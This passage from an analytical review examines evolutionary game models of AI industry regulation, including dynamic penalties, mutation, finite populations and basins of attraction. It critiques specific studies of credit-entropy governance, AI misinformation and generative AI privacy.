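A variable fine can supply one. Suppose that the fine in the inspection game is 50x instead of 10, where x is the share of firms that violate, and that nothing else changes. The equations become

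x' = x(1 − x)(4 − 50xy)

y' = y(1 − y)(10x − 2)

Regulators are still indifferent at 20 per cent violation. The fine there is 50 × 0.2 = 10, so firms are still indifferent at 40 per cent inspection, and the equilibrium does not move.

Its stability changes, though, because the firms' diagonal entry in the Jacobian was zero and is now x(1 − x) times −50y, or −3.2. The other entries remain −1.6, 2.4 and 0, so the eigenvalues solve λ² + 3.2λ + 3.84 = 0 and are about −1.6 ± 1.13i. Disturbances shrink by a factor of about 7,000 during one full turn, so the circling is barely visible. Every path that starts with both parties mixed converges to the 20–40 state.

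Partial compliance can also become stable if violating becomes less profitable as more firms do it. Suppose the fine stays at 10 but the gain from violating is 5 − 5x instead of 4. The equilibrium is again 20–40, and the eigenvalues are about −0.4 ± 1.92i, so partial compliance would be stable without any action by government.

Making payoffs depend on a party's own share of violators can also destabilize partial compliance. An enforcement office may be able to collect only a fixed total in penalties, so each violator pays less as violators multiply. With a fine of 2/x, which is also 10 at 20 per cent violation, the eigenvalues become 1.6 ± 1.13i and the swings grow. The effect on stability depends on whether violating becomes less or more attractive as it spreads.

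Modellers in several fields have used the stabilising version. *Research on the evolutionary game of environmental pollution in system dynamics model* models a government and polluting firms, finds no evolutionary equilibrium under a static penalty, and recommends a dynamic one. Tian, in *Dynamic Penalty Evolutionary Game and Computer Simulation of Cooperative Promotion*, models a manufacturer that can punish a retailer for failing to share in promotion. The system cycles under a static penalty and settles at a mixed strategy under a dynamic one.

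### The credit-entropy model of AI companies

*Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy*, by Cheng, Chen and colleagues, models AI regulation with dynamic penalties. The parties are companies, government and the third-party auditors whose approval a company needs to operate.

The study's fourth parameter set is meant to produce fluctuation. With fixed rewards and fines, a compliant company earns 62, plus 100 in support if government supervises. A rule-breaking company earns nothing if its auditor is strict. If the auditor is negligent, the company earns 148 after paying a bribe of 20, but is fined 200 under supervision. A strict auditor spends 10 on the work and receives 20 in support under supervision. A negligent auditor saves the 10 and collects the bribe and a share of any illicit revenue, but is fined 15 under supervision, or 30 if the company broke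 the rules. Government gains 50 in reputation by supervising and loses 50 by not supervising. When it supervises, it pays the support for compliant companies and strict auditors, and the damage from collusion falls from 90 to 30.

These numbers are enough to check every corner by hand. In the table, x is the share of compliant companies, y is the share of active supervision, and z is the share of strict auditors.

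| State (x, y, z) | Who would gain by switching alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | government | 160 |
| (1, 0, 0) | companies | 86 |
| (0, 1, 0) | companies | 214 |
| (0, 0, 1) | companies, government, auditors | 62, 80, 72 |
| (1, 1, 0) | auditors | 25 |
| (1, 0, 1) | auditors | 10 |
| (0, 1, 1) | companies, auditors | 162, 22 |
| (1, 1, 1) | government | 20 |

In the fixed-penalty model, at least one party has an incentive to change strategy at every corner (a state where each party uses a single strategy), so the model has no stable state. Six of the corners form a loop. When everyone behaves well, government stops supervising, then auditors slacken, and then companies start to cheat. Government then resumes supervision, companies comply, and auditors become strict again.

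Cheng and colleagues instead report that government keeps actively supervising while companies and auditors fluctuate, with wider swings when the parties start out less willing to comply. This cannot happen with the fixed payoffs. Under constant supervision, companies gain at least 162 by complying, so all of them would comply. Auditors would then gain 25 by being strict, and the fluctuation would stop. The loop depends on government ending its supervision once companies comply and auditors are strict, because it is then paying 120 in support for a benefit of 100. Cheng and colleagues say in one sentence that the fluctuating run used the dynamic model. That may explain the mismatch, but if so, the run does not show what happens under fixed penalties.

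The proposed cure is to tie rewards and fines to *credit entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a party's compliance is. For a share x it is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

which is 0 when the party is unanimous and 1 when it is evenly split. The study then defines F(x) = x − aH(x), with a = 0.3 in the simulations. Under the "linear" scheme, government multiplies the company's reward by F(x) and the company's fine by 1 − F(x), and does the same for auditors with F(z). The "nonlinear" scheme keeps the rewards and adds 20/F(z) to the company's fine and 50/F(x) to the auditor's.

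In simulations starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the linear scheme quickly damped the swings but led to a state that Cheng and colleagues call not ideal. Under the nonlinear scheme, companies and auditors both came to comply, and government could then relax its supervision.

The published formulas do not support this end state. In the study's list for the dynamic scheme, the corner (1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of E1 + E2 − F − L, where F here is the government's gain in reputation. This equals 20 with the fourth parameter set, so the government switches strategy. The corner (1, 0, 1), with relaxed government and full compliance, has an eigenvalue equal to the auditors' cost of 10, so the auditors switch strategy.

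A mixed state close to full compliance is no more stable, because the rewards counteract the fines. A fine that falls as compliance spreads stabilizes the mix, like the 50x fine above, but a reward that rises as compliance spreads destabilizes it by making the more common choice more attractive to companies. With these numbers, the reward's effect outweighs the fine's for companies once more than half the auditors are strict, and for auditors once more than two-thirds of companies comply. At any mixed equilibrium in that region, the trace of the Jacobian is positive, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part.

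The extra terms of the nonlinear scheme do not change this, since a company's extra fine depends on the auditors' share and an auditor's depends on the companies' share. They also introduce a fault, because F(z) is zero when no auditor is strict and again when about 24 per cent are, and negative in between. The extra fine is therefore infinite at about 24 per cent, and below that it becomes a payment to the rule-breaker.

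The convergence in the plots probably comes from rounding in the computation. With an advantage of 162, the share of compliant companies gets so close to 100 per cent within about a quarter of a time unit that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 100. After that, cheating cannot return in the equations, however large its payoff.

### Newcomers and mistakes

In a real industry, a strategy that has died out can return, because new firms arrive without knowing what works and established ones experiment or make errors. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, call this *mutation* and represent it by adding a term M(c − x) to the equation for each strategy's share, x. M is the rate at which members drop their strategy and choose again, and c is the probability that they then choose that strategy.

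The term subtracts M from every diagonal entry of the Jacobian, so every eigenvalue at a given point falls by M. The eigenvalues at a centre have real parts of zero, so even a small M makes the cycles die out. With M = 0.1 and newcomers who choose each strategy half the time, the inspection game settles at 19.7 per cent violation and 41.9 per cent inspection, with eigenvalues of about −0.16 ± 1.96i. M directly contributes 0.1 of the damping, and the rest comes from a slight shift in the equilibrium.

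The cycles can decay very slowly. At M = 0.1, a disturbance shrinks by about 40 per cent in each cycle, but at M = 0.01 it shrinks by only 5 per cent and takes about 13 cycles to halve. Bauer and colleagues warn that with little mutation, a short period of observation may not be enough to tell a decaying cycle from a permanent one.

Mutation does not stabilize every mixed state. Bauer and colleagues contrast matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, with a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise. The coordination game's mixed equilibrium has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, so a small M leaves one eigenvalue positive. A large M makes any equilibrium stable, and above some threshold only one equilibrium remains. But as M grows, that equilibrium moves toward c, and the outcome depends more on newcomers' habits than on the payoffs. The fully mixed states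 of three-party models usually have an eigenvalue with a positive real part, and rare mistakes will not make such states stable.

Mutation also keeps compliance slightly short of unanimous. Suppose a firm's payoff is 2 lower if it cheats than if it complies, and firms choose afresh at a rate of 0.1, with half of them picking cheating. The share of cheats then settles near 0.1 × 0.5 / (2 + 0.1), or 2.4 per cent. This partial compliance is stable because firms start cheating as fast as others stop. Bauer and colleagues prove that in any such state no strategy's payoff exceeds its party's average by more than the mutation rate, M, which limits how far the state can be from equilibrium.

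*Logit dynamics* puts the randomness into the choice itself. Members revise their strategy from time to time and choose strategy i with probability proportional to e^(σf_i), where f_i is its payoff. When σ is zero they choose at random, and when σ is very large they almost always choose the best strategy. In the inspection game with a fixed fine of 10,

x' = 1/(1 + e^(−σ(4 − 10y))) − x

and the equation for regulators has the same form. Each diagonal entry of the Jacobian is −1, because members leave their current strategy at a constant rate. The eigenvalues therefore have a real part of −1 for any finite σ, and the mixed state is always stable. At σ = 1 it has 21 per cent violation and 53 per cent inspection.

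With more parties or strategies, stability can depend on the amount of noise. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Bifurcation analysis of an asymmetric three-player three-strategy game with logit dynamics*, study a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors. Agreeing with an influential player pays α when that player wins, and disagreeing costs α when that player's choice beats one's own. They combine logit choice with mutation at a rate μ and prove that, for α above 1, the even mixture is stable only if σ is below

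σ₀ = (9/2)(3μ + 2)/(α − 1)

With α = 2, the threshold is 9 without mutation and 10.35 with a mutation rate of μ = 0.1. Above it, players respond so sharply to payoffs that the shares of the three strategies oscillate.

### Finite populations

The replicator equation describes populations so large that chance averages out. A country may have only a few dozen companies that build advanced AI systems, and in a group that small a practice can spread or vanish by chance. Both Alalawi and colleagues and *Trust or Check?* therefore also study finite populations.

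In these models, a member copies a randomly chosen peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), where s is the peer's payoff advantage and β is the *strength of selection*. At β = 0 the probability is always 1/2, and at high β members nearly always copy a peer with a higher payoff. If members could only copy, everyone in each party would eventually use the same strategy and never change. The models therefore let members occasionally switch to a random strategy, which is again called mutation.

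The calculation becomes simple if mutations are so rare that each one either takes over its party or disappears before the next occurs. The system then spends almost all its time at corners. The chance that a single mutant takes over is its *fixation probability*. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, point out that the other parties stay unanimous while this happens, so the mutant's advantage s stays constant. With the copying rule above and a party of N members, the fixation probability is

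ρ = (1 − e^(−βs)) / (1 − e^(−βsN))

or 1/N if the two strategies pay the same. These probabilities determine how often the system moves from one corner to another, and hence the fraction of time it spends at each, called the *stationary distribution*. Veller and Hayward mention two populations of 20 members with four strategies each, which have about three million possible states. The method reduces these to the 16 pure profiles.

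For the inspection game with its fixed fine of 10, 50 firms, 50 regulators, β = 0.1 and equally frequent mutations in both parties, the method gives a cycle through four states. When nobody violates and nobody inspects, a first violator gains 4 and takes over with a probability of 33 per cent. Once all firms violate, a first inspector gains 8 and takes over with a probability of 55 per cent. A first firm to comply then gains 6 (45 per cent), and once all firms comply, a first regulator to stop inspecting gains 2 (18 per cent). Moves in the opposite direction are negligible, because a mutant that loses 2 takes over only about once in 100,000 attempts. The system stays longest in the state where all firms comply and all regulators inspect, since the gain from leaving it is the smallest.

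| Corner | Share of time |
|---|---|
| No violation, no inspection | 24% |
| All violate, no inspection | 14% |
| All violate, all inspect | 18% |
| No violation, all inspect | 44% |

Firms violate 32 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 20 per cent under the replicator equation. At nearly every moment either all firms violate or none does, so this is not partial compliance in the ordinary sense. The 32 per cent depends on β, the strength of selection. If selection is very strong, every advantageous mutant takes over, the system spends 25 per cent of its time at each of the four corners, and violation averages 50 per cent.

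When the deterministic model has several stable corners, the stationary distribution gives the share of time the populations spend at each, regardless of where they start. Veller and Hayward's example is a man and a woman who prefer different outings but would rather go together than apart. With 20 members in each population and a selection strength of 0.1, their formula implies that the populations spend 91 per cent of the time at the two coordinated corners, split equally.

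The long-run ranking can contradict the usual test of stability. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which studies populations of AI agents, explains that a state may resist every small invasion and still be displaced by a rare sequence of mutations that moves the population into another state's basin of attraction. The usual test considers one disturbance in an infinite population, while in the finite model disturbances never stop.

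The small-mutation limit is a strong assumption for an industry where firms constantly enter and experiment. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes that the approximation remains valid beyond the strict limit, while Veller and Hayward say it works best when populations are not too large. In a large population, mutants appear more often and need longer to take over, so several may be spreading at once.

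### What a policymaker can infer from stabilising penalties

Making the fine rise with the violation rate builds a stabilizing mechanism into the model, so the resulting stability follows from that assumption and would hold for firms in any industry. If violation rises and falls because firms and inspectors keep reacting to each other, a fine that promptly follows the violation rate would reduce the swings. Data are needed to establish whether AI companies' compliance fluctuates in this way.

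Stabilising compliance does not necessarily increase it. With a fine of 50x, where x is the violation rate, violation settles at 20 per cent, the same as its average while it was cycling. Doubling the fine to 100x halves inspection and leaves violation at 20 per cent. A fine proportional to the violation rate also rules out full compliance, because a lone violator would pay almost nothing. If regulators commit to inspecting 45 per cent of the time, a fixed fine of 10 eliminates violation, while the 50x fine leaves it at 17.8 per cent. A fine with a minimum, such as 10 + 20x, avoids this problem and still damps the cycle.

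The effect of doubling the fine depends on the assumed rule of adjustment.

| Rule of adjustment | Violation at the original fine | Violation at double the fine | Does the system settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, fixed fine | 20% on average | 20% on average | No, it circles |
| Replicator equation, fine of 50x | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Replicator equation with mutation, M = 0.1 | 19.7% | 18.3% | Yes, slowly |
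| Logit choice, σ = 1 | 21% | 12% | Yes |
| Finite populations, β = 0.1 | 32% of the time | 26% of the time | No, it moves between corners |

The payoffs are the same in every row except the second, where only the form of the fine differs. A policymaker deciding whether to double the fine would therefore need evidence on how firms and regulators adjust, as well as on what they gain and lose.

Real enforcement often responds to violations, which is an argument for modelling penalties as dynamic. Legislatures raise fines after scandals, and agencies run campaigns against practices that have become common. A model with a fixed fine leaves this out, so adding it may correct an error. Cheng and colleagues point to China's market regulator, which built companies' credit ratings into its random inspections and has since found problems in inspections 51.9 per cent more often on average.

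That figure is evidence for better targeting, which is not the mechanism in the equations. A credit rating depends on one company's record, whereas F(x) depends on the compliance rate of the whole industry. Under a credit rating system, a company with a bad record would face more scrutiny even if all its competitors behaved well, but the study's formula would set its basic fine close to zero in that case.

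A fine that adjusts slowly does less to stabilise partial compliance. Suppose that the fine in the inspection game moves gradually toward 50x, with an average delay of five time units, and that a small cycle takes about three. The equilibrium is still stable, but a disturbance loses only about 4 per cent of its size per cycle. Cheng and colleagues recommend that the credit record cover the past year when an industry is young, the past three years as it develops and the past five in a crisis. Penalties would then respond most slowly when collusion is spreading.

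## How far does the starting point decide the outcome?

The eigenvalue test identifies the states that survive a small disturbance. If two or more states pass it under the same payoffs, the outcome depends on where the system starts. The test cannot determine which state the system will reach because it describes only what happens close to each one. Multiple stable states are common. Song and colleagues found at least two stable equilibria in 41 per cent of randomly generated three-party games.

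In a single population with two strategies, the starting point can decide the outcome. Suppose a reporting standard is worth adopting only if more than 40 per cent of companies use it. A population that starts at 41 per cent ends with universal adoption, and one that starts at 39 per cent ends with none. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) describes the general case, in which a threshold between 0 and 1 separates the starting points that lead to each outcome (the two basins of attraction). With three parties, the possible shares form a cube, and the threshold becomes a surface that divides it.

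### Two stable states in the misinformation model

Li and colleagues' misinformation model has such a surface. With the payoffs used for the simulation in the first section, the equations reduce to

x' = x(1 − x)(6y + Kz − 10)

y' = y(1 − y)(6x − 3)

z' = z(1 − z)(xy + 2)

where x is the share of truthful companies, y the share of users who adopt their output and z the share of active regulators. K stands for F(1 + α), the reward plus the fine, and so measures how much regulation favours truthful companies over untruthful ones.

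As in the earlier simulation, all regulators end up regulating. Two corners can then be stable. In the bad one, (0, 0, 1), companies produce falsehoods and users ignore them. A company that switched to the truth there would get no reward from users, so K alone would have to cover the extra cost of 10, and the bad state is stable when K is below 10. In the good one, (1, 1, 1), users adopt what companies produce. Market return and reputation cover 6 of the 10, so the good state is stable when K is above 4. Both states are stable when K is between 4 and 10.

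When K = 8 and the start is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the companies' bracket is −7.2 and the users' bracket is −1.8, so truth and adoption both decline. Regulation spreads, but even if every regulator were active, the companies' bracket would be at most 6 × 0.2 + 8 − 10 = −0.8, so neither decline can reverse and the system ends in the bad state. With the same K and a start of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the brackets are 1.2 for companies, 1.8 for users and 2.64 for regulators. All three shares rise, and each rise increases the other brackets or leaves them unchanged, so the system ends in the good state.

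Intermediate starting points are harder to analyze. The second row of this table comes from solving the equations numerically, and the other rows follow from the signs of the bracketed terms.

| Start (x, y, z), with K = 8 | End state |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1), bad |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1), bad |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | (1, 1, 1), good |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (1, 1, 1), good |

The middle rows differ only in the initial share of active regulators, and in both, all regulators are active by the end. When half of them are active at the start, companies lose by telling the truth and begin to stop. By time 0.7, about 82 per cent of regulators are active, but only about 20 per cent of companies are still truthful and 32 per cent of users still adopt. Once fewer than a third of users adopt, even full regulation is not enough to make telling the truth the better choice for companies.

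The speed of adjustment matters for the same reason. If regulators adjusted ten times as fast as companies and users, the start at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would lead to the good state. This change would not affect which corners are stable, because every eigenvalue would keep its sign. The equations assume that all three parties adjust at the same speed, and Li and colleagues do not discuss that choice.

### A test that missed the window

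Li and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the starting point. They varied each party's initial share from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, which gives 64 starting points, and followed each for 30 units of time, with F at 1 and 2 and α at 1 and 10. All 64 paths led to the bad state under the weak incentives and to the good state under the strong ones, so they concluded that the outcome did not depend on the initial configuration.

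The four combinations tested correspond to K = 2, 4, 11 and 22, none of which lies inside the window between 4 and 10. At K = 2, the companies' bracket is at most −2, so every start must lead to the bad state. At 11 and 22, full regulation gives truthful companies the higher payoff even with no users, so every start must lead to the good state. K = 4 is exactly on the edge of the window. There the most favourable of the 64 starts, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), narrowly fails to reach the good state, because the share of truthful companies falls below half when about 93 per cent of users have adopted, and users then begin to leave. At K = 5, the same start leads to the good state, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) still leads to the bad one. The test was sound in design, but adding K = 5 would have reversed its conclusion.

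Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough check in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*. They study a single population whose members can contribute to a common pool, contribute nothing, or contribute and also pay for protection against a shared disaster. Under some payoffs three states are stable: everyone contributes, nobody does, or free riders coexist with protectors. To map which starting mixtures lead to each state, they ran the model from 45,451 of them, then repeated the calculation over a longer run in case some paths had not yet settled.

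### What a start in the middle hides

In the misinformation model, the incentive K needed for a good outcome depends on the starting point. An industry that is already truthful needs a K of only a little more than 4 to stay so, while one stuck in the bad state needs more than 10 to leave it. A sweep of K from the usual start at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would not reveal this difference. It would show a single switch from the bad state to the good one between K = 9.25 and K = 9.5, and a reader would wrongly infer that incentives of about 9.4 are necessary.

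A game theorist might defend the midpoint as a neutral starting point. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compared three ways of choosing between equilibria when two parties have two strategies each: the one reached from the midpoint, the one with the largest basin, and the *risk-dominant* one, for which the product of the two parties' losses from switching alone is larger. An equilibrium that is both risk dominant and reached from the midpoint also has the largest basin.

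The misinformation model with K = 8 satisfies both conditions if all regulators are active from the start. At the good state, a company would lose 4 by switching and a user would lose 3, a product of 12. At the bad state, the losses are 2 and 3, a product of 6. The path from x = y = 0.5 also leads to the good state, so the good state has the larger basin. But if only half the regulators are active at the start, the path from the same midpoint leads to the bad state. The theorem covers two parties, and adding a third that takes time to adjust can reverse the outcome.

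Starting a simulation from the middle does not affect the outcome when the payoffs leave only one stable state. Yao and colleagues simulated seven sets of payoffs in their privacy model, all from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In each set, either the company or the user has a strategy that gives it a higher payoff whatever the others do. Once that party settles on its strategy, the other must settle too, and then the government, so every interior starting point leads to the same corner. A modeller can check for this in a few lines of algebra. Li and colleagues' sweep of the fine also passes the check, because users gain by adopting even when all companies lie.

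Where the check fails, a difference of a few percentage points in one initial share can decide the outcome. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* gives an example from its model of users, developers and media. If half the developers start out safe, safe development and informed use rise and fall in a lasting cycle, but if 45 per cent do, with the same payoffs, all developers become unsafe and all users refuse to adopt.

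The paper also includes runs from 1,172,286 starting points, spaced two percentage points apart, with slightly different payoffs, and 38.6 per cent of them ended in the collapse. This figure measures the size of the collapse's basin of attraction, and it would be the probability of collapse only if every starting point were equally likely. There is no reason to assume that. The printed equations also multiply the growth of each user strategy by one minus its share, a factor that does not belong in the replicator equation when growth is measured against the party's average. The factor slows common strategies more than rare ones, so the standard equation could give a different percentage.

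The learning rule can also move the boundary between basins. *Basins of Attraction* constructs three-strategy games in which the basins under the replicator equation and under *best-response learning*, where players switch to whichever strategy is currently best, have an arbitrarily small overlap. In these games, almost every starting point leads to different end states under the two rules.

### Stopping the clock too early

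Most of Li and colleagues' runs ended at time 10, which is too soon to show the final outcome near the edge of the window. With K = 10.5, for example, the bad state is unstable, but a path that comes close to it leaves very slowly, because a truthful company there has an advantage of only 0.5.

From a start of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), about 1 per cent of companies are truthful at time 10 and almost no users adopt, so a modeller who stopped there would record the bad state. At time 30, nearly all companies are truthful but still almost no users adopt, which looks like a third outcome. Adoption passes 50 per cent only at about time 38. At K = 11, the same start takes about 20 time units, so the 30 that Li and colleagues allowed for their 64 starts were enough, but 10 would not have been.

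During the long wait at K = 10.5, the share of adopting users falls below one in 10²¹. In any real population, that would leave no adopters to copy, so recovery would depend on newcomers who try the product without copying anyone.

A simulation stopped too early can also look like partial compliance. In one of their sweeps, Li and colleagues describe the "stationary proportion" of truthful companies as rising with the market return. With the market return at 3, the reputation loss at 8, the cost of truth at 20 and α = 3.6, about half the companies are truthful at time 10, but the proportion is still changing then, and all companies eventually become truthful.

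### The generative AI privacy model

Wang and colleagues present the effect of the starting point as one of the main findings of their study of privacy in generative AI. They call each party's initial share its "initial willingness" and set it to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, which gives 27 combinations across the three parties. In the state they consider ideal, users disclose personal information, providers protect it actively and government regulates actively.

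Wang and colleagues report that four of the 27 starts reach this state or come close to it. In three of them, users and government both start at 0.8, while providers start at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In the fourth, users and providers start at 0.8 and government at 0.5. They summarize this as requiring both users and government to start out highly willing, but in the fourth case a moderately willing government is enough when providers are also highly willing, so the only condition common to all four is a high starting share of willing users.

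The equations include random disturbances. For users, the change over a short time is

dx = x(1 − x) f dt + σx(1 − x) dω

where f is the payoff advantage of disclosing and ω is *Brownian motion*, a path made of independent random steps. The computer advances by 0.01 units of time and draws each step from a normal distribution with variance 0.01. The number σ sets the strength of the noise, usually at 0.5. Because of the factor x(1 − x), the noise disappears when a party is unanimous, so it cannot bring back a strategy that has died out. The printed equations for providers and government use the same ω, which means that one shock hits all three parties at once.

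This noise is weak compared with the payoffs. Measured on the scale log(x/(1 − x)), the noise has the same strength at every share x. Over three time units, noise at σ = 0.5 typically moves a party by about 0.9 on this scale, while a steady payoff advantage of 1 moves it by 3. Most of the study's payoffs lie between 5 and 25. Random shocks can therefore change the outcome mainly when the starting point is close to the boundary between basins, or when the gains and losses nearly cancel.

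Near such a boundary, the study's curves are hard to interpret because each is the mean of ten runs. If seven runs ended with every provider protecting privacy and three with none, the mean would be 70 per cent, the same as if 70 per cent of providers protected privacy in every run. Plotting the ten runs separately would distinguish these cases.

Wang and colleagues advise government to make sure first that users are highly willing to disclose, and then to raise its own willingness to regulate. The model cannot directly support this advice, because initial willingness is an input that no policy in the equations affects. The results for payoffs are more useful, since policy does affect payoffs. When claiming redress after a leak costs users little or nothing, all three parties reach the ideal state from a low, medium or high start. Doubling the compensation for a leak lets them reach it from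 a medium start too. Large market leaders also reach the ideal state from a medium start. Specialised providers, whose protection costs are lower, protect privacy actively from any start, even without government regulation, but the smallest providers hardly ever do. How much the starting point matters therefore depends on the payoffs. Wang and colleagues set many of these by judgement, and they acknowledge that their results lack empirical support.

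### Can anyone measure an initial share?

Predicting an outcome with such a model requires knowing the current state of the real system. For AI companies, an auditor could conceivably estimate this by taking a sample and counting those that meet a definition of truthful or safe conduct. But the estimate would have to be precise. In the media model, starting with 50 per cent safe developers leads to a lasting cycle, while starting with 45 per cent leads to collapse. In an industry with 20 companies, that difference is one company. Real companies are also safe in some products and careless in others, so the count would depend on how the auditor classified them.

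Users' shares are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe a privacy paradox, in which users worry about leaks but disclose information anyway because they want the service. If so, a survey of willingness would underestimate the share of users who actually disclose, which is the share the equations need.

For a national government, the share is usually a probability, which nobody can observe directly because the government has either enforced a law or not. If the regulator makes many enforcement decisions, a modeller could estimate the probability from them, but those decisions would already reflect how companies behaved at the time. The starting date is also arbitrary. A model that starts when a law takes effect may begin in a different basin of attraction from one that starts when the first products appear.

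Even a rough measurement of the starting point can be enough to predict the outcome when the system is far from a boundary between outcomes. With K = 8 in the misinformation model, any start with at most 40 per cent truthful companies and at most 30 per cent adopting users leads to the bad state, whatever the regulators' share. Publishing such regions would give policymakers something to compare with data, which a single path from the midpoint does not.

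### When a temporary policy has lasting effects

A system shows *hysteresis* when it stays in a new state after the cause of the change has gone. This gives governments an opportunity to make a lasting change with a temporary policy. Suppose that the misinformation model is stuck near the bad state with K = 8, with every regulator active but only 1 per cent of companies truthful and 1 per cent of users adopting. Raising K to 22 makes truthfulness profitable for companies even without any users. Companies switch first, and after about two units of time more than a third of users have adopted. The government can then return K to 8, and the shares of truthful companies and adopting users both continue to rise.

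*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) proposes a temporary intervention for populations locked into a wasteful technology. The planner raises a control parameter, which may represent a tax, past a critical value and then returns it to zero. The population stays with the better technology after the tax is gone. In theory, one abrupt increase and one abrupt decrease are enough, but the planner can take smaller steps where abrupt changes are impractical. The tax does not have to push adoption of the wasteful technology down to the original threshold, because the population tips while adoption is still above it.

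A policy can move a population out of a bad state only if it changes payoffs in that state. In the misinformation model, market return and reputation do not benefit a lone truthful company when no users adopt, so raising them cannot end the bad state, though it makes the good state easier to keep. Li, Li and colleagues found a similar obstacle in a model where protection works only when enough members of a group pay for it. Making protection more effective does not help the first protector in a population of free riders, because that protector bears the cost and protects nobody.

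The effect lasts only if the permanent policy stays inside the window. Li and colleagues' baseline has K = 3, and if the government returned to that level after a temporary campaign, companies would lose 1 by telling the truth even with every user and regulator on their side. Hysteresis also makes lapses hard to reverse. If a budget cut held K below 4 until most companies had switched to falsehood and most users had left, restoring K to 8 would not bring them back, and the government would have to raise it above 10. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026), which models people who pay into a common fund or cheat, treats tipping points and hysteresis as the reason to model change over time, since a list of equilibria does not describe how a society gets from one to another.

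Whether the starting point has a permanent effect depends on chance and newcomers. In the media model's simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, users and developers occasionally try a random strategy. Even when every developer started out unsafe and every user refused to adopt, the simulated populations reached high levels of cooperation without any policy. In a small industry with frequent experiments, the starting point may therefore matter only for a while, and the effect of a temporary policy would fade in the same way.

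## How far do the chosen payoffs decide the outcome?

The starting point affects the outcome only where the payoffs allow more than one stable state. The modeller chooses those payoffs, including both of the payoffs compared in each condition for a stable corner.

In Li and colleagues' misinformation model, companies stay truthful at (1, 1, 1) if F(1 + α) + L1 + R1 > C1. This condition restates the assumption that a company earns more by telling the truth than by lying when users adopt and regulators are active.

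Papers in this literature usually call the point where the two sides are equal a critical threshold and advise governments to exceed it. Here the threshold is C1 − R1 − L1 − F, the fine at which lying stops being profitable. An economist could calculate it from the payoff table without a replicator equation, a Jacobian or a simulation.

Such thresholds are still useful because they show which quantities a regulator would have to measure. They can also show that a quantity does not matter to a given condition. For example, R1 and L1 do not appear in the companies' condition at (0, 0, 1).

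### What survives a change of numbers

Payoffs in these models have no natural unit, so it matters which results depend on the particular numbers. In a three-party model, each party faces four combinations of behaviour by the other two, and prefers one of its two strategies under each. The stable corners depend only on these twelve preferences. Replacing every company payoff with its cube, or applying any other function that keeps the payoffs in the same order, would leave the same corners stable.

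Other results are more fragile. The table assumes the replicator equation.

| Change to the numbers | Stable corners | Mixed equilibria | Basins of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to both of a party's strategies | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every party's payoffs by the same positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply one party's payoffs by a positive number | Same | Same | Can change |
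| Any other change that keeps each party's payoffs in order | Same | Can change | Can change |

Multiplying one party's payoffs makes that party adjust faster, which can move the boundary between basins of attraction. Under logit choice or copying in a finite population, even multiplying every party's payoffs by ten matters, because it has the same effect as making every member ten times as responsive to payoffs.

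The number of parameters also overstates how much a model contains. The thirteen parameters in Li and colleagues' model enter the equations in only seven combinations, and four ratios decide which corners are stable. At the values the paper uses most often, market return and reputation together cover 60 per cent of the cost of truth, and reward plus fine cover 30 per cent. Users gain by adopting once half the companies are truthful. Regulators gain by acting whatever the other parties do, because their benefits exceed their costs by twice the extra return R2. These four statements are easier to check or dispute than a list of thirteen numbers.

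### Does truthful AI content need both regulation and market pressure?

Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone. They find that truthful production becomes stable only when rewards, fines, reputation loss and user incentives together pass critical thresholds, but their table of stability conditions contradicts this.

Market incentives alone can keep companies truthful and users adopting when nobody regulates, which is the corner (1, 1, 0). This corner is stable when L1 + R1 > C1, L2 + V1 > C2 and C3 > Bg + Dg + R2. All three conditions hold if R1 = 8, L1 = 3, C1 = 10 and C3 = 13, with the other values as before. A company that switched to falsehood would then lose 1, a user who stopped adopting would lose 3, and a regulator that began to regulate would lose 1.

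With these numbers, the bad state without regulation, (0, 0, 0), is also stable. A start at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) leads there, while a start at (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) leads to truthful content, so market incentives can only preserve honesty that already exists in this industry.

If users adopt regardless of what companies do, companies can become truthful even without regulators. In one of their simulations, Li and colleagues set L2 = 15, V2 = 4 and C2 = 5, so users gain by adopting even when every company lies. With R1 = 3, L1 = 8 and C1 = 10, the market reward for being truthful is 11 and the cost is 10. Li and colleagues observed that companies at this cost end up truthful whatever the size of the fine. Regulators were active in that simulation, but the companies' equation gives the same outcome without them from every interior starting point.

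Regulation alone can also be enough, even when R1 and L1 are both zero and the market does not reward truth at all. If regulators gain by acting and F(1 + α) exceeds C1, all regulators end up acting, then all companies tell the truth, and then users adopt. In the two strongest incentive settings that Li and colleagues ran from 64 starting points, F(1 + α) exceeded C1, so regulation was enough without market rewards.

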